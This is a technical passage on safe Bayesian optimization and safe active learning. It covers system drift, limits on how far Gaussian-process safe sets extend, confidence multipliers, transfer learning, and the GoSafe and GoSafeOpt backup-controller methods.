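If a system drifts, a safe input may become unsafe, so a benchmark has to compare each query with the safe region at that time. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer handle drift by giving the GP time as an extra input, so that old readings count for less. They tested this on two artificial systems, with 8 initial measurements followed by 100 queries.

In one system, the function rotates with a period of about 12.6 time steps, and the safe region rotates with it. Fewer than 0.5% of the points were unsafe. In the other system, the safe region shrinks to about half its size over the run, while the range of the function grows more than 150-fold. Between 3.5% and 3.8% of the points were unsafe, above the 2.3% that the test allows. With 500 runs, this excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

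The unsafe rate in the drifting system was almost the same for all three selection rules, so the choice of rule does not explain the excess. A more likely cause is that the model uses a single kernel for the whole run. This kernel assumes that the function varies by about the same amount at all times, which is badly wrong for a function whose range grows 150-fold. Parameters fitted to the early period, when the function varies little, would make σ too small later.

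The paper gives these figures as shares of all points. If those points include the 8 initial measurements, which were safe by design, then 3.8% to 4.1% of the queries were unsafe.

The fuel-system runs were longer, with 1,000 steps each. The rates of 2.5% and 0.8% are both "satisfying" by the authors' standard, but they mean averages of about 25 and 8 unsafe points per run. Nearly every run contained a violation, unless a few runs accounted for most of the unsafe points.

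For a drifting system, it helps to report the rate of unsafe queries separately for different parts of the run. An overall rate of 3.6% could mean 3.6% throughout, or 1% in the first half and 6.2% in the second. In the latter case, the model is becoming less accurate as the system drifts, and a longer run would probably have an overall rate above 3.6%.

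## Why coverage stops growing

In many runs, the true-positive (TP) area levels off well below the safe share of the pool. A poor selection rule can cause this, but so can the layout of the safe inputs. Suppose half of the pool is safe, with 30% in one region and 20% in another, and all the seeds lie in the larger region. A run that maps only the larger region, and does so perfectly, has a TP area of 0.30 and a recall of 60%. If the model cannot certify any input in the smaller region, changing the selection rule will not help, because the rule can choose only from the safe set.

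*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling oscillations in which heat and sound reinforce each other, demonstrates this with SafeOpt on a single input. The safe settings run from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. SafeOpt started in the lower range and found the best setting there, but it could not reach the best setting overall, at 14.

Whether a gap exists depends on the threshold. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a low threshold lets a cautious algorithm reach the global optimum through inputs that perform poorly but are safe. A higher threshold can make those inputs unsafe and block that route.

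### How far a measurement reaches

Inputs far from all the data normally fail the safety test because the GP's prediction there returns to the prior. Li and colleagues prove a theorem that describes this effect in terms of distance. Let x be an untested input and N the number of readings.

1. Choose a small kernel value δ. For common kernels there is a distance r beyond which the kernel value is at most δ. If x is at least r from every measured input, all N entries of k_N(x) are at most δ.
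2. The predicted mean at x is then at most Nδ/σ_n². This holds because the inverse matrix in the formula for the mean can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/σ_n², and because the theorem assumes that the squared readings average at most 1, as they do for normalized data.
3. The predicted variance at x is at least s² − Nδ²/σ_n², where s² is the prior variance.
4. The probability that x is safe is therefore at most

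Φ((Nδ/σ_n² − T) / √(s² − Nδ²/σ_n²))

If this ceiling is below Φ(√β), x cannot enter the safe set. Li and colleagues show that a small enough δ always exists if √β is positive and unexplored inputs fail the test under the prior alone. (The formula can be slightly off when its numerator is negative, but x then has less than a 50% chance of being safe and fails the test anyway.) The proof does not depend on the selection rule, so the limit applies to SAL and to SafeOpt with the pointwise test.

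Their example has ten readings, a noise variance of 0.01, T = 0, and a Matérn-5/2 kernel with prior variance 1 and a fitted length scale of 0.1256. With δ = 0.002, the mean is at most 10 × 0.002/0.01 = 2, and the variance is at least 1 − 10 × 0.002²/0.01 = 0.996. The ceiling is therefore Φ(2.004), almost exactly the probability that √β = 2 requires. This kernel falls to 0.002 at 4.485 length scales, or 0.563, so the model cannot certify any input more than about 0.563 from all ten measured inputs.

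The safety function in the example has two safe regions, and the ten readings lie in the left one. Li and colleagues report a gap of more than 0.7 between the regions, though their printed formula gives about 0.67. Even the smaller gap is too wide for the model to identify the other region as safe from those readings.

### What the theorem leaves open

The real safe set is usually much smaller than the theorem's outer limit. With the same kernel and noise, a single reading of 1.0 gives a theoretical radius of 0.40, but the pointwise test certifies inputs only out to 0.046. Most of the difference comes from step 2, which in effect divides by the noise variance (0.01), whereas the exact formula for one reading divides by 1.01.

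The radius also grows with the number of readings, since more readings could in principle add up to a higher mean. If the length scale stays the same, the radius passes 0.7 at about 80 readings. The theorem alone therefore does not prove that a long run can never reach the right-hand region, although Li and colleagues conclude that it cannot. In their plots, further sampling in the left region barely changed the safe set, which supports their conclusion in practice.

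The theorem also depends on assumptions about the kernel and the prior mean. Refitting the kernel with double the length scale doubles the radius r. The theorem does not cover a cosine kernel, because its correlations do not fade with distance. With a prior mean that is high in the right places, the model could certify distant inputs without nearby data. The theorem also does not rule out a run crossing gaps narrower than r.

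SafeOpt's neighbor test has a shorter reach. The version by Tokmak and colleagues, which also defines the reachable set, subtracts B d_k(x, x′) from the lower bound at a safe input x. With a prior variance of 1, the function's value never exceeds B, so for T = 0 the test can succeed only if d_k is at most 1, which requires a kernel value of at least 0.5. For the kernel in Li and colleagues' example, the two inputs can then be at most about 0.13 apart. As long as the confidence band holds, the test cannot cross a wider gap, however many readings the run collects.

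### Changing the multiplier

The table shows how √β affects both distances for the same kernel, noise and threshold.

| √β | Tolerance α | Theorem's radius, ten readings | Actual reach of one reading of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.53 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.56 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.61 | 0.087 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Lowering √β from 2 to 1 nearly doubles the actual reach, so the safe set fills its own region in fewer queries. But this change widens the theorem's radius by only 8%, because the kernel falls so steeply that halving the required kernel value adds little distance. To bring the radius to 0.7, the user would have to accept a 40% chance of an unsafe result at the edge of the safe set.

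Lowering √β increases coverage but also admits unsafe area. Suppose that lowering it from 2 to 1 admits 300 more inputs in a pool of 5,000, and that their unsafe probabilities, which must lie between 2.3% and 15.9%, average 8%. If the model is right, 276 of these inputs are expected to be safe and 24 unsafe, which raises the TP area by about 0.055 and the false-positive area by about 0.005. Once the measurements have located a region's boundary, lowering √β adds little coverage, because the inputs just beyond the boundary have predicted means below T and are excluded at any positive √β.

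Raising √β has the opposite effects and can stall a run inside a single region. Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that a poorly chosen initial set combined with a conservative setting may keep the algorithm from exploring beyond that set. If the confidence band is too wide, the run never starts. When coverage plateaus very early, with the safe set still close to the seeds, the cause is therefore more likely to be √β or the length scale than a gap.

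### Data from a related system

The theorem assumes that the model uses only readings from the system under study. Li and colleagues' transfer methods also use readings from the source system. These may include a reading at the input in question, which would then no longer be far from all the data.

In the simpler transfer methods, the new system's safety function is the source function plus a correction. Suppose the source data establish that the source's safety value at x is 1.0, the new system has no data nearby, and the safety threshold T is 0. The predicted mean at x is 1.0, and σ is the prior standard deviation of the correction. If σ is 0.3, the lower bound with √β = 2 is 0.4, and x enters the safe set however far it is from the seeds. If σ is 0.7, the bound is −0.4 and x stays out. *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) illustrates the same effect with simulation data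 as the source, which enlarged the safe region both when the correlation with the real system was slight and when it was high.

Li and colleagues tested whether transfer helps a run cross the gaps between safe regions by counting the separate regions each run reached. They labeled every point of a fine grid as safe or unsafe and grouped adjacent safe points with a *connected-component labeling* algorithm, which in two dimensions joins a safe point to any safe neighbors above, below, left and right. They assigned each query to the region of its nearest grid point. A region counted as explored once it contained one query, since the safe set can grow from that query.

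| Method | GP1D | GP2D | Branin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAL | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Parameters learned from source data, then fixed | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Simple transfer, source parameters fixed | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Simple transfer, all parameters refitted | 1.78 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Flexible transfer | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |

Branin has two safe regions. The transfer methods found both in every run, while plain SAL never left the one where it started. Every GP1D function has at least two regions, so an average of 1.79 regions found per run means that at least a fifth of the runs stayed in one. The GP2D functions have safe regions of many sizes scattered over the space. Some are probably close together, which may be how plain SAL occasionally reached another one. A tiny region counts as much as a large one in these averages.

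Li and colleagues did not count regions on the other three datasets. The grid becomes too large with three or more inputs, and noisy recordings make the labels unreliable.

The method with fixed parameters also stayed near its starting region. Li and colleagues suspect this is because it had only one source. Another reason may be that it uses the source data only to choose the GP's parameters. If its prior mean is flat, its predictions far from the new system's data return to the prior, as plain SAL's do.

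The benchmark requires shared safe regions, which favors transfer. On the GP datasets, the seeds also came from the largest shared safe region. Li and colleagues dropped the requirement in the Branin test where three sources did much better than one, so a single source may have had no safe data in the new system's other safe region.

The first query across the gap may also be unsafe. The model has to estimate the size of the correction from the region where it has data on both systems, so if the systems differ more elsewhere, σ will be too small there. On GP1D, the transfer methods made more unsafe queries than plain SAL, though still within the tolerance. If the systems are unrelated, Li and colleagues expect a transfer model to do no better than plain SAL, or worse if its kernel cannot treat the two systems as independent.

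Computing time can also be an obstacle. On the 13-input engine data, the last refit took about 10 seconds for plain SAL and 19 for simple transfer with fixed source parameters, which computes the source's part of the matrix only once. Refitting all the parameters took 503 seconds, and the flexible method took more than an hour.

### Stopping an experiment in time

The methods described so far determine whether an experiment is safe before it starts. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) monitors a robot's state during the experiment and can stop a dangerous trial. It tunes a controller in three stages.

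1. Run SafeOpt on the controller settings, always from the usual starting state.
2. When that yields nothing new, vary the starting state as well, to learn from which states each known controller keeps the system safe.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the search space. If the system reaches the edge of the states known to be safe, switch to a backup controller that is safe from there.

If a trial in stage 3 finishes without a switch to a backup controller, the algorithm adds its settings to the safe set and resumes the earlier stages around them. A stopped trial might not have failed if it had continued, so the algorithm may repeat it once it has found more backup controllers.

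Like SafeOpt's, the safety guarantee needs a norm limit and slope limits. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if the best controller's whole path stays within states that the algorithm can learn are safe.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real pendulum that a rotating arm has to keep upright. The global search began after 20 rounds of stage 1 and 100 of stage 2. Most of its trials ended early, but it eventually found another safe area with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. A constrained optimizer that tolerates failures found similar controllers in 28 and 18 rounds, with 10 and 7 failures. The comparison with SafeOpt is less clear, because the GPs had a length scale of 0.01 for settings that range from 0 to 1. With a length scale that short, SafeOpt could not have covered much in 20 rounds even if there had been no gap between the safe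 areas.

Stage 2 needs a grid over the system's states, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), in *GoSafeOpt*, avoid the grid by storing every state that the system passes through in a safe trial, since the same controller is also safe when started from that state. A risky trial may continue in state x only while some stored state x_s, with its controller, satisfies

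ℓ ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

Here ℓ is the lower bound on that controller's safety value, L_x limits how fast safety changes from state to state, and Ξ is the farthest the system can move between two sensor readings. With ℓ = 1, L_x = 2 and Ξ = 0.1, the system is allowed to move up to 0.4 away from a stored state. If a slower sensor raises Ξ to 0.5, the allowed distance falls to zero.

A grid search of a simulated robot-arm task confirmed that there was a separate safe region. In 20 runs of 200 trials, GoSafeOpt reached this region but SafeOpt never did. GoSafeOpt's best result was within 0.007 of the grid search's. On average, 99.9% of its trials were safe (all but about 4 in 4,000), compared with 100% for SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt's failures happened during its ordinary SafeOpt stage, which has no backup controller. Sukhija and colleagues note that a larger β would prevent these failures but slow the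 search.

Both methods work only if the danger builds up visibly and a controller can reverse it. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of a trial, not on total exposure, because switching to a backup controller cannot undo the exposure so far. Neither method would help with drug dosing, since a dose cannot be withdrawn halfway.

### Seeds in several regions

The simplest way to cross a gap is to place seed data on both sides. The safe set then grows from each group of seeds, without needing source data or a backup controller. But an expert can supply seeds only for regions they already know to be safe. Li and colleagues, in their work on amortized safe active learning, observe that the initial data usually come from the central area of a safe set, so a run has only one place to start.

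The choice of seeds in a benchmark can make coverage look better than an engineer with one tested operating point could expect. Kim and colleagues draw their seeds at random from all the inputs whose values clear the threshold by 1.96 noise standard deviations, so the seeds may fall in several regions. Reporting coverage of the seeded regions next to overall recall separates the effect of where the seeds fell from how well the run covered those regions. In the example at the start of this section, the run has a recall of 60% but has covered 100% of the region that contained its seeds.
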